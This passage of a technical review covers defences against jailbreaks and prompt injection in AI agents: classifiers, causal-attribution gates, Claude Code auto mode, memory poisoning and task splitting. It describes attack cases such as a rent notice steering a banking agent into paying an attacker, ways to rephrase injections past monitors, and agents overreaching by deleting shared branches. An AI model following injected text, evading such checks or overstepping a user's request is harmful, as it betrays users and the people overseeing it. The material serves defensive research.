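The final system had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, and in about 1,736 hours of testing, testers found no attack that got answers to all eight questions at that level of detail. But the counts for the three newer systems are too small to show which is the most secure. A bounty programme can also miss attacks that better-equipped experts would find. Using automated tools and a lot of effort, experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two exchange classifiers.

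In December 2025, the final system ran on real traffic without blocking anything, and it would have refused about one request in 2,000. Some of those requests may have been harmful, so the share of legitimate requests refused could be lower. The rate is low partly because the system covers only a narrow group of dangerous subjects, so people who work on those subjects could be refused much more often than average.

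The design responds to both attacks and harm. The exchange classifier checks the prompt before the model answers, so it can block an attack that the model would have resisted. The classifier also responds to signs of an attack in the answer, because Anthropic trained its input classifiers to block ciphers, and some jailbreaks make the model write in something similar to a cipher.

The probe is closer to a harm-triggered defence, since its training labels record whether the exchange contains harmful content. But Cunningham and colleagues deliberately trained it not to forecast harm. Two answers can share a harmless opening even if only one later becomes dangerous, and ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of about 0.5 for that opening. Their method gives little weight to tokens that the probe scores as harmless, so the probe can rate the opening as safe and raise its score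 only when the harmful part appears. The method also averages scores over neighbouring tokens, so a single suspicious word doesn't stop the answer.

Waiting for more text makes early false alarms less likely but reduces the warning StreamGuard is meant to provide. Waiting is reasonable when an answer becomes dangerous only after many detailed steps, as weapons instructions usually do. It is much riskier when a single sentence can cause harm, or when an agent can act before the gate has processed enough text.

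## How is harm predicted when the model can act through tools?

Before an agent sends an email or moves money, it has to write a tool call, which names the tool and gives its arguments. The software running the agent can have a gate check the call before running it. The call is already complete, so the gate doesn't have to guess how a half-written answer will end. It also doesn't have to decide whether the text the agent read was an attack. If the agent ignores an injected instruction, it never writes the attacker's call, so the gate has nothing to block and the user's work continues.

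### Sources and sinks

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes this approach in terms of source-sink analysis, a method from traditional security engineering. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the system, such as an email the agent reads. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as following a link or sending information to a third party. An attack needs both, so a defender can stop it by blocking either one.

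Defending only the source is hard when the attack looks like ordinary work. OpenAI cites an email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that read like a routine follow-up about a company restructuring. It claimed that the user's assistant had full authorisation to submit an employee's name and address to a compliance system. When the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about a new employee process, the attack worked half the time. OpenAI compares detecting such an email to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

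At the sink, the gate can check more narrowly whether the assistant is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. ChatGPT's Safe Url feature makes this check. When it detects such a transmission, it either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to find another way. OpenAI reports that most of these attacks fail earlier because the model refuses, but it gives no error rates for Safe Url.

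Some limits on sinks require no prediction. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will deceive the worker, so the company caps the refunds.

Checking only the sink doesn't show whether the user wanted the action. Paying an unfamiliar account is dangerous, but a user may need to do it to pay a new plumber. Two defences from 2026 are designed to separate these cases by testing what caused the tool call.

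### Rerunning the agent on weakened text

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, describe an attack on a banking agent that can illustrate both defences. In a simplified version, the user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and update the monthly rent payment. The notice says that the rent will rise by 100. An attacker has added that the file is only a preview, and that unlocking the rest requires a payment with a friend's bank details in the subject line. The agent proposes this call:

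send_money(recipient = attacker's account, amount = 1, subject = friend's account number)

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, test whether the agent would still propose the call if the notice lost its power to give orders. Their defence works as follows:

1. It holds the call and has a language model rewrite the tool results. Structured data becomes ordinary sentences, and commands become descriptions. For example, an order to send a report becomes a statement that, according to the text, someone should send it. A stricter setting also weakens the reasons the text gives for an action.
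2. It runs the same agent again with the same earlier actions but the rewritten results. Keeping the earlier actions fixed prevents the two runs from drifting apart for unrelated reasons.
3. It compares the calls. If the second run doesn't use the same tool, AttriGuard blocks the original call. If the second run makes an identical call, AttriGuard allows it. If only the arguments differ, a language model judges whether the original call still fits the user's task.
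4. After a block, it gives the agent an empty result and a warning to continue with the user's task.

In the second run, the notice would only report that a payment should be made to unlock the file. The agent should then update the rent without paying, and AttriGuard would block the payment because the second run contains no matching call. The rent update should appear in both runs because the user asked for it.

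The agent still acts on the original text because rewriting can lose details it needs. When He and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini act on the rewritten text alone, it completed 61.8% of clean tasks, compared with 70.6% under the normal design.

### Removing parts of the context

CausalArmor checks only privileged actions, such as sending, writing or executing, and lets searches and reads through. For each privileged call, it measures how much less likely the call becomes when one part of the context is missing:

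influence of X = [log P(call | full context) − log P(call | context without X)] / length of the call in tokens

For the payment, it takes these steps:

1. A small model, usually Gemma 3 12B, calculates the probability of the call with the full context, without the user's request, and without each tool result in turn. CausalArmor uses a separate model because many hosted models don't provide these probabilities.
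2. It compares the influences. Suppose the call has 20 tokens and its log-probability is −10 with the full context, −12 without the user's request and −50 without the notice. (These numbers are invented.) The influence of the request is 2/20 = 0.1, and the influence of the notice is 40/20 = 2.
3. It flags each tool result that has more influence than the request. An operator can make the test stricter by subtracting a margin, τ, from the influence of the request.
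4. A language model deletes the instructions from the flagged notice and keeps the facts, including the rent increase.
5. CausalArmor replaces the reasoning the agent has written since reading the notice with a placeholder, and the agent chooses its action again.

The fifth step is needed because the agent may already believe the attacker's claims. In one of Kim and colleagues' runs, the agent had reasoned that it must pay to unlock the file, and it paid even though the defence had cleaned the notice. Across their tests, leaving the old reasoning in place raised the average attack success rate from 0.29% to 1.75%.

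Kim and colleagues also prove a limit on the chance that an attack succeeds during a task:

P(success) ≤ T × M × exp(−(β + γ))

T is the number of steps, M is the number of malicious actions available, and β is the agent's preference for the correct action once the untrusted text is removed. γ measures how far the cleaned text favours the correct action over a malicious one. With 10 steps, 5 malicious actions and β + γ = 10, the limit is about 0.2%. But the proof assumes, without showing, that the language model will remove the injection when it cleans the text. In the published algorithm, the agent's new action runs without a second check.

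### Attack success, completed work and cost

Both groups tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on AgentDojo with the "important message" attack and got similar results without a defence. He and colleagues measured time under a different attack, which also names the tools the agent should use.

| Measure | No defence (AttriGuard study) | AttriGuard | No defence (CausalArmor study) | CausalArmor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
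| Attacks that succeeded | 33.0% | 0.0% | 32.5% | 0.6% |
| Clean tasks completed | 57.6% | 67.4% | 53.6% | 56.3% |
| Attacked tasks completed | 31.3% | 50.0% | 32.5% | 50.9% |
| Time under attack | 1× | 2.8× | 1× | 2.0× |

Both defences let the agent complete more tasks under attack than it did without protection, whereas blocking a whole tool result usually means it completes fewer. The gains on clean tasks probably come from variation between runs or small changes to the prompt, since neither defence is meant to improve performance on those tasks.

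The trade-off is worse for models that already resist most attacks. With CausalArmor, attack success against Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 2.3% to zero, but the share of clean tasks completed fell from 89.4% to 82.5%. For Gemini 3 Pro, clean task completion fell by about six points. Cleaning every tool result with PromptArmor reduced completion further, to 74.2% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 77.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. Clean tasks took 1.2 to 1.3 times as long with CausalArmor as with no defence, and 1.8 to 2.2 times as long with PromptArmor.

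AttriGuard's extra run takes a lot of time and compute on long tasks. With Llama 3.3 70B, the average time rose from 14 to 41 seconds and the number of input tokens doubled. The share of clean tasks completed fell from 59.8% to 54.4%, with the largest loss on travel tasks, which can need up to 18 tool calls. The two runs can differ for harmless reasons at each call.

He and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks in which the attacker knew the defence, received its feedback and had 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. Attacks succeeded against AttriGuard in 6.6% of cases with Gemini and 9.8% with Llama, compared with 29.5% and 41.0% against PromptArmor. The Gemini result for AttriGuard reflects four successes, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 16%. Every successful attack on AttriGuard had the same goal of getting the agent to visit a particular website. The attacker could replace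 the command with a mention that the website had more information, which made the visit look like a reasonable part of the user's task.

CausalArmor's hardest test was DoomArena, where an attacking model reads the conversation and edits a shop's product database accordingly. CausalArmor cut attack success against Gemini 3 Pro from 88.9% to 3.7%, while the share of attack-free tasks completed fell only from 73.6% to 71.0%. However, the attacker did not optimise its attacks against CausalArmor.

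An attacker might try to evade the defence by spreading an instruction over several tool results, but Kim and colleagues found that in their multi-step attacks, most of the influence still came from one decisive passage. Repeating the instruction could be simpler. If two files contain the same instruction, removing either one leaves the other in place, so both might appear to have little influence. AttriGuard avoids this weakness because it rewrites all the tool results at once.

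### Auto mode in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users to approve most commands and file changes. Users accepted 93% of these requests, and many stopped reading them carefully. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a replacement that separately checks what the agent reads and what it does.

The input check scans tool results for signs of prompt injection. When it finds any, it adds a warning but still passes the text to the agent.

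The action check first applies fixed rules. Reads and file edits inside the project go ahead without review, while shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a classifier based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The classifier's first stage gives a one-word decision and favours blocking. If it flags the action, a second stage reasons about the same information before deciding.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. This stops a hijacked agent from arguing for its action and keeps injected text away from the classifier. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to an outside address. The classifier never reads the file, but it can still recognise that the user didn't ask the agent to send the passwords.

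Auto mode also covers harm without an attacker. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" and it tried to delete branches on the shared server. A prompt-injection detector would have found nothing, but the action was destructive and the user might have meant only local branches.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

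| Classifier | Ordinary actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but also lets more dangerous actions through. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for overreaching actions could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as authorised by the user. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't give permission to overwrite the code's history.

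Even a 0.4% false-positive rate adds up over a long session. If errors were independent, an agent making 200 tool calls would have a 55% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once. Auto mode therefore returns the reason for the block and tells the agent to look for a safer method. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it escalates to the user, or ends the session if no user is present.

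An outside evaluation, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found a higher miss rate on deliberately ambiguous tasks, partly because file edits escaped review.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later study with 1,053 paid testers. The researchers replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89%. The testers were not working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than usual. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show which method stops more legitimate work.

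Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the code repository, its overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Among attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed.

Anthropic also commissioned a prompt-injection test from Trajectory Labs. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate without auto mode was only 0.09%, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to stop. The attacks had been optimised against an older Claude model, not against auto mode. Results from OpenAI's Codex, a competing coding agent with its own automatic review, are clearer evidence of what such reviews can add. Its review reduced attack success against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.0% to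 5.8%.

According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, new interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor now start in auto mode. Some actions still require the user's approval, including certain commands that would delete critical files.

### Actions that make failure unavoidable

Blocking an action is useful only if doing nothing is safe. A car heading for an obstacle will crash if its agent refuses to steer. Some actions do no damage themselves but remove the last chance to prevent it. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems with control theory, the study of how to steer a system over time.

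They start with a failure margin, ℓ, which measures how far the current state is from failure. For a car, it could be the distance to the nearest obstacle. The safety value of a state *z* is:

V(*z*) = max over policies of (min over time of ℓ)

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. For each policy, the formula finds the closest the system ever comes to failure, and V is the result for the best policy. If V is negative, the agent cannot avoid failure. Q(*z*, *a*) is the same value if the agent takes action *a* next. The guardrail allows the agent's action when Q is positive and otherwise substitutes the action with the highest Q.

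An invented shopping example shows why the gate has to predict beyond the next step. A cart contains $80 of goods, the budget is $50, and the agent can remove only two items before checkout. The two most expensive items cost $20 and $15. The agent proposes removing a $5 item, which would lower the total to $75. Even if it then removed the $20 item, the cart would still be $5 over budget. Q depends only on the total at checkout, so it is −5 for this action. Removing the $20 item first and then the $15 item would bring the total to $45, so Q for removing the $20 item is +5 and the guardrail chooses that action instead.

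Real states are too complicated to calculate these values exactly. Pandya and colleagues trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to estimate them by trial and error in simulators. In a driving simulation, the trained model, ReGuard, reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs when it chose every action. The rate was 39.5% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 85.2% for a version of the guardrail with exact information about the world.

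Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard to protect three other driving agents. It increased safe arrivals for all of them, whereas a classifier that could only stop the car did not. Adding a recovery policy barely helped, because the classifier was trained to recognise only an immediate crash and often intervened too late.

The shopping results are much weaker evidence. ReGuard and GPT-4o each stayed within budget in seven of eight tests, compared with five for the Llama model ReGuard was built from.

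ReGuard also tends to overestimate its ability to recover. Of the driving actions that led to failure even when ReGuard took over afterwards, it classified only 56% as unsafe and would have allowed the rest.

This method would be difficult to use for an office agent because it needs a simulator that reliably shows when an action causes harm, and there is no obvious way to simulate everything that could follow from a leaked contract. Each guardrail also has a fixed definition of failure, so a new spending limit or privacy rule could require retraining. None of the tests included an attacker. ReGuard reads a text description of the world, so someone who could falsify that description might mislead the guardrail as well as the agent.

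### Harm without a suspicious action

If an injection makes an assistant change the account number in an invoice summary, a gate on tool calls has nothing to check, and the user may then pay the wrong account. He et al. exclude attacks that work through text alone, and CausalArmor checks only privileged tools. An operator worried about false answers needs a separate check on the text.

Actions that seem only to read information can still cause harm. For example, an agent can leak a password by including it in the address of a web page it requests. A gate that treats every web request as harmless would allow this, so the operator's list of sinks has to include requests to outside addresses.

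Causal tests also have difficulty when the user delegates a decision to untrusted text. If the user asks the agent to complete a to-do list that anyone can edit, an attacker can add an item. The user's request then supports the attacker's action, so AttriGuard may allow it. He and colleagues removed such tasks from their tests. Kim and colleagues' original banking example is close to this case, because the user tells the agent to follow the file's instructions "precisely".

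### Consequences missing from the tool call

The same command can be harmless in one place and destructive in another. In Git, the system programmers use to track changes, `git reset --hard` discards uncommitted work. It may do little damage if there is no such work, but the command alone isn't enough to tell whether any exists. Uploading code to a repository may also be routine if the repository is private, but could expose company secrets if it is public.

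Auto mode's classifier had this problem partly because it doesn't receive tool results. When a user said "cancel my job", the agent searched a shared computing cluster and tried to cancel the job with the closest name. The classifier couldn't tell from the call alone who owned the job or whether the agent had invented the job's identifier. Seeing the search results would have helped the classifier but also exposed it to any instructions hidden in them.

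Anthropic's later versions give the classifier selected facts instead. The classifier now receives the repository's Git status before commands that could discard work, and auto mode checks whether an upload's destination is public, private or trusted. This improves predictions for risks the developers have anticipated, but other actions can still have consequences the classifier has no information about, including harm that builds up over several steps. Anthropic therefore also restricts what its agents can reach, using sandboxes, virtual machines and controls on outgoing network traffic.

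## What is lost when a recognised attack is let through?

The most direct harm from letting a recognised attack through is a breach that a simpler defence would have prevented. Other harms appear only when an attacker keeps trying or when the attack text does damage in a later session.

### Breaches the gate misses

In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) first built their defence around a risk gate. A classifier scored each prompt, and the system protected the model only from prompts that the classifier flagged, so that the defence wouldn't burden ordinary users. Out of 300 harmful requests from HarmBench, the classifier cleared 116 as safe, and these reached the unprotected model. They made up 39% of the requests but produced 73% of the successful attacks, and Bayoumi and colleagues removed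 the gate.

These figures imply that a cleared request was about four times as likely to succeed as a flagged one. Part of the difference is that cleared requests did not get the defence's protection, but the classifier also seems to have missed the more dangerous requests. Against Qwen2.5-7B, 79 of the 300 attacks succeeded despite the gated design. If 73% of those came from cleared requests, about half of the cleared requests succeeded, compared with 34% of all requests when the model had no defence. Perhaps a request whose harm is hard to recognise tends to get past both the classifier and the model's own safety training. If so, an operator who multiplies the two failure rates as if they were independent will underestimate the risk.

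This gate looked for risky prompts, so the 116 requests were not recognised attacks that it let through. A gate trained on the target model's own breaches should do better, but it will still miss some, as BASIS missed 12 of 45 when attackers optimised against it.

The best solution is to keep some protection on everything the gate clears. In the final design, every prompt gets input hardening, which marks the user's text as data and reminds the model of its safety obligations. The model then rereads its answer in a fresh context, and the system replaces the answer with a refusal if the model judges it harmful. Attack success on the fixed test was 9.7% for Qwen and 4.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 26.3% and 14.7% for the gated design. The two designs use different protections, so removing the gate doesn't explain the whole improvement.

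The check on the answer is harm-triggered, and on Qwen it cut attack success from 18.3% to 9.7%. The full defence also raised refusals of harmless XSTest requests from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. Bayoumi and colleagues attribute most of this increase to the hardening. That is clear for Llama, where the check caused only 4 of the 64 wrong refusals. On Qwen, the check caused 16 of the 49, but the undefended model already refused 24 harmless requests, so the check probably accounts for most of the 25 that the defence added.

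### Repeated attempts

Let *q* be the chance that a single attempt breaches the model and passes the gate. The attempt fails with probability 1 − *q*. If attempts are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so:

P(at least one success in *n* attempts) = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

With one of BASIS's prompt templates, 1.2% of attacks on sentiment classification still succeeded. At that rate, an attacker would have an 11% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts and a 45% chance in 50.

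Real attempts are not independent. Some tasks are much easier to attack than others, so successes cluster on the easy tasks and extra attempts on the hard ones achieve little. This makes the formula overestimate the risk. But if an attacker learns from failures, *q* rises over time and the formula underestimates it.

The table compares the formula with three sets of results. The first row comes from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the two coding results from Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, and the web results from Chen and colleagues. For the web tests, the rate per attempt is the success rate of the original injection, before the attacker started rewriting it.

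| Test | Success per attempt | Attempts allowed | Predicted if independent | Observed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 2.68% | 200 | 99.6% | 67.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding, with injection probes | 0.39% | 200 | 54% | 27.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, web pages | 2.05% | 64 | 73% | 31% |
| GPT-5.5, web pages | 0.49% | 64 | 27% | 65% |

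Clustering is the main pattern in the first four rows. In the coding test without probes, for example, 13 of the 40 scenarios withstood all 200 attempts. A separate safety classifier passed 57% of the requests in that test to the older Opus 4.8, so the result reflects both models. GPT-5.5 shows the opposite pattern. It resisted more of the original injections than Sonnet 5 did, but fell to more than twice as many adapted ones. A model's resistance to familiar attacks is therefore a poor predictor of its resistance to a persistent attacker.

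In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) tested persistence with a swarm of 16 attacking agents that shared notes and tried to make a target model call an unrelated, harmless tool. The targets had no external safeguards. With Gemini 4 Argon as both attacker and target, the swarm succeeded in 13% of 100 scenarios within 150 queries and in 34% within 320. A constant chance of success per query would have given about 26% by 320, so the later queries may have been more productive, although with only 100 scenarios the difference could be chance. The attacker's skill mattered more than extra queries, as Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded against the same target in at most about 1% of scenarios within 150 queries.

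Resending the same text is less useful to an attacker than trying new versions. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) includes a test on a very small open model. Repeated attempts were close to independent, but resending one prompt lowered the estimated chance of success within ten attempts.

An operator can let a recognised attack through without letting the attacker continue. Suppose the detector recognises a share *d* of failed attempts, and the operator cuts off the source after the first one it recognises. Each attempt then ends in a breach (probability *q*), a detected failure (probability (1 − *q*)*d*) or an undetected failure, after which the attacker tries again. The chance that a breach comes before the first detection is:

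P(breach before detection) = *q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*d*)

If each attempt has a 1.2% chance of success (*q* = 0.012) and the detector recognises 90% of failed attempts (*d* = 0.9), a source that is cut off after the first detection has a 1.3% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 45% for 50 unrestricted attempts. Waiting for a third detection before cutting off the source raises the chance to 3.9%. If the detector recognises only half of the failures, the chance is still only 2.4% when the source is cut off after the first detection.

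The calculation assumes that the operator can identify the source. In a jailbreak, the source is the user's account, and the attacker may be able to open another. In an indirect injection, it is the document, sender or website that carried the text, and the operator has to restrict that. Suspending the user's account instead would give the attacker a way to interrupt the user's work.

An attacker can also reach many users at once. Anthropic gives the example of an email sent to a thousand inboxes, where an agent may summarise each copy. If the average chance of a breach is 1.2% per inbox, the expected number of breaches is 12, whether or not the outcomes are independent. A per-user limit on detections wouldn't help, because each user receives only one copy. The service has to share detections across users and quarantine the email everywhere after the first few detections.

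### What an attacker learns from a block

When an attack-triggered defence refuses a prompt, the attacker learns that the detector recognised it. A refusal from a harm-triggered gate can be more useful to the attacker, because it suggests the attack would have worked. The attacker can then keep the general approach and look for a version with a lower predicted-harm score.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, measured how much an attacker can gain from seeing only whether a service allows or blocks each request. The attacker chose among several methods of wording requests, adding irrelevant requests and switching accounts. An attacker using a standard learning algorithm to choose had a success rate of 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for one who kept to a single method. The service couldn't learn in the same way, because blocking a request doesn't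 show whether the sender was an attacker.

An attacker may gain little from seeing the model's replies rather than just learning that an attempt failed. Bayoumi and colleagues gave an attacking model with 7 billion parameters ten attempts at each of 100 harmful requests. It got past the layered defence on 48 requests when it could read Qwen's replies and on 41 when it was told only that each attempt had failed, a difference that could be chance. The attacking model may also have been too small to use the replies well. More revealing information can help a stronger attacker. Kurakin and colleagues found that Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in 8% of scenarios when it could read the target's reasoning and in none when it couldn't.

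An operator can make a block look like an ordinary refusal by the model, with the same wording and a similar delay. This takes little effort, but it denies honest users an explanation. The attacker in Bayoumi and colleagues' study gained much more from extra attempts than from the replies, so limiting attempts is likely to protect more than disguising blocks. In an indirect injection, the attacker often can't see the result unless the agent contacts them.

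### Text that acts in a later session

An injection that the model resists can stay in the conversation after the model answers and influence the next step. An agent with long-term memory may also store it.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes an email that falsely says the user wants copies of outgoing invoices sent to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but one with memory may store the claim as a preference and apply it to every later invoice, long after the email has left the agent's context.

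To measure this, they joined AgentDojo tasks into 155 sequences of sessions and added hostile text to one tool result in one session. Each later session started with a fresh context plus whatever the memory system retrieved. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent did what the attacker wanted in a later session, so the text could affect the result only through memory. All five memory systems were susceptible, but to very different degrees. Optimising the text for a particular memory system increased attack success by about 2% to 31%.

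The text can also spread. If an agent retrieves the false preference and acts on it, the memory system may record that action as a new entry. Deleting the original entry then leaves the new one in place.

*Hidden in Memory* (2026) found that outside content could plant false memories about the user in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Prompt-based defences worked inconsistently across models and adaptive attacks.

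These results show a gap in the labels used to train a breach predictor. If the labels describe only the next answer, an attack that leads to a normal summary but also plants a false memory counts as resisted. Neither study measures how often text that the agent resisted in the first session causes harm later, so the extent of this harm is unknown.

Detection can reduce the harm without refusing the task. In *MemoryDojo*, the memory system receives a record of the session when it ends, including the tool results. The agent doesn't have to call a tool to save the hostile text, so a gate on tool calls would have nothing to check. An operator can remove flagged passages from the record before the memory system processes it. The user still gets the summary, and the only loss from a false alarm is a missing memory. When the agent saves memories through a tool, the gate can treat the save as a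 privileged action, like a payment.

### Harm divided among requests

A harmful task can also consist of steps that each look harmless. Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, built 253 such tasks, including data theft and tampering with audit records. A language model split each task into an average of about six requests. The agent received these one at a time and had no memory of earlier requests, but the changes it had made to files and databases remained.

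Six of the seven agents refused between 88.3% and 96.4% of the tasks when given them whole. When the tasks arrived in parts, the same agents refused at least one part in 5.5% to 16.6% of cases, and full success rose from at most 2.8% to between 42.7% and 68.3%. Three separate safety classifiers each labelled about 97% of the individual requests harmless.

Attack-triggered defences have the same weakness, because the separate requests contain few signs of an attack. Predicting harm one request at a time doesn't fix this, since each prediction may be correct.

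The gate can do better if it adds up weak evidence. Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, estimate the risk at each turn of a conversation from the activations of an open model. They then keep a running total:

G_t = max(0, G_{t−1} + Λ_t − κ)

Λ_t is the log-odds of harm at turn *t* (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of harm to the probability of no harm), and κ is its average in harmless conversations. Suppose κ is −3, a risk of about 5%, and an attacker keeps every turn at −2, a risk of about 12%. No turn looks dangerous alone, but each adds the difference of 1 to a running total, so an alarm set at 4 sounds on the fourth turn.

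When the total is close to the alarm level, SafeDream also simulates a few more turns, some with hostile messages and some with harmless ones. If the hostile versions lead to much higher risk, it raises the alarm early. On three test sets, the alarm came on average 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the model complied. Safety classifiers that judged each turn separately raised theirs after it had complied. SafeDream gave false alarms in 6.6% to 8.0% of harmless conversations. That is too many for automatic refusals in most products, but it may be acceptable if an alarm only triggers a closer check.

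A running total works only if the operator knows which requests belong together. Sun and colleagues studied attackers who split a task across separate accounts and combine the answers elsewhere. If three accounts each ask for a different piece of code, the requests look the same whether they come from three programmers or one attacker, so no rule based only on those requests can tell the two cases apart.

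They calculated how many legitimate requests an ideal defender, one that knew exactly which function each request provided, would have to refuse to stop all 91 harmful tasks. If every legitimate user appeared under a new account and nobody could retry, it would have to refuse 17.5% of legitimate requests for the same functions, compared with 0.8% if legitimate users had stable, recognisable accounts. Real defences did much worse. When allowed to refuse at most 1% of these legitimate requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones, the best defence tested on the main set of tasks still let 97.6% of attacks succeed.

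Better harm prediction can't show which accounts are linked. Sun and colleagues suggest adding evidence or restrictions from outside the text, such as reliable identity checks, payment, rate limits and narrower tool permissions.

Agents give the defender another chance to stop an attack, because they often do something harmful before the last step. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) notes that an agent working through a divided task typically takes steps such as accessing credentials several requests before the one that completes the task. A gate that checks each action could stop the task there, even without identifying the final goal.

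### Failed attacks as evidence

An operator who acts only on predicted breaches may discard the evidence from failed attacks. Someone who submits 40 jailbreaks that the model resists has shown clear intent, and the next one may work.

The solution is to block text based on the probability of a breach and log it based on the probability of an attack. For each detected attack, the log can store the text, its source, both probabilities and what the model did next. Repeated jailbreak entries can lead to a review of the user's account. For an indirect injection, the review should concern whoever wrote the text, and the owner of the document may need a warning.

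Network security has long separated detecting an attack from blocking it. An intrusion detection system records suspicious traffic, while an intrusion prevention system can also block it. Snort, a widely used program that can do both, has separate alert categories for attempts to gain administrator privileges and for successful ones. If someone attacks a Linux server through a flaw that exists only in Windows, the attack can't succeed, but the security team learns from it that someone is probing the network. The analogy is limited because a server either has the flaw or doesn't, while a model may resist an injection today and follow a slightly different version tomorrow.

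Most alerts can be false even when the detector is good. If a detector catches 98% of attacks and flags 2% of clean inputs, and one input in 1,000 is an attack, only about 5% of its alerts will be for real attacks. One alert therefore justifies keeping a record but not suspending an account. Repeated alerts are stronger evidence, though a security researcher may trigger many for legitimate reasons.

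Logged attacks can also improve the defence. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes training an automated attacker against the company's browser agent. One attack it found was an email that made the agent send the user's resignation to their chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent on such attacks and uses the records to improve its monitoring and other safeguards. It can also use techniques it observes in real attacks. Attacks that pass a harm-triggered gate are especially useful because the operator can see whether the model followed them, which isn't possible when an attack is blocked.

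A log of failed attacks doesn't prove that a model is safe. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, made this point about an assistant that had withstood 6,000 public attempts. If those attempts were independent and similar, their success rate would be below about 0.05% with 95% confidence. The result provides very little evidence about an attacker with a better method. Willison still advises against deploying a system in which an injection could cause irreversible damage.

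### Responses between passing and refusing

A gate can remove the hostile text, as PISanitizer and CausalArmor do, instead of passing the attack unchanged or refusing the whole input. This leaves the model less to resist and keeps the text out of later steps. Removal works well when the injection is separate from the information the task needs, but badly when the user asks for a translation of the whole document or the agent must follow a legitimate instruction from a third party.

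A defence can keep all the text and warn the model instead, but this depends on the model obeying the warning. A safety reminder in every prompt cut the success of Bayoumi and colleagues' ten-attempt attack from 47.7% to 16.3% on Llama, but only from 74.3% to 60.3% on Qwen. On Llama it also raised refusals of harmless XSTest requests from 8.0% to 22.8%. Dong and colleagues added a warning only when a probe flagged an attack, which avoided much of the damage to clean tasks, but the model gets no warning about attacks the probe misses.

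Restricting tools limits the damage if the model follows the attack. After a detection, an agent could continue to read and summarise but lose the ability to send messages or make payments for the rest of the task. OpenAI's Atlas offers a broader restriction, a logged-out mode in which the agent works without access to the user's accounts. Both restrictions suit a support ticket that only needs a summary, but they don't help much when the task is to pay an invoice.

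Passing a flagged request to another model, as Anthropic's cybersecurity classifier does, can create a new risk, because a model that is less able to help with a cyberattack may also be easier to hijack. In one coding test of Fable 5.1, injections succeeded in 9.77% of the requests that the older Opus 4.8 answered instead and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The two groups may have differed in difficulty, since the classifier selected which requests to pass on, and the two success rates were almost equal on the Gray Swan benchmark. An operator should still test the fallback model's resistance to injection before relying on it.

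The last option is to ask a person. OpenAI's browser agent asks for confirmation before actions such as completing a purchase or sending an email. Confirmation lets a legitimate action continue after a false alarm, but people become careless when they see many requests, as many Claude Code users did. With a detector, the agent can ask only when it has read suspected hostile text, rather than before every email, and can show the user the email's recipient, its contents and the passage that raised the alarm.

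## How should the blocking threshold be set and calibrated?

A gate that outputs a breach probability still needs a threshold, and the right one depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that an input breaches the model, *B* the cost of a needless refusal and *L* the cost of a breach. Refusing is a mistake only if no breach would have happened, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *B*. Letting the input through has an expected cost of *p* × *L*. Refusing is cheaper when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *B*, which gives the rule:

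Refuse if *p* > *B* / (*B* + *L*)

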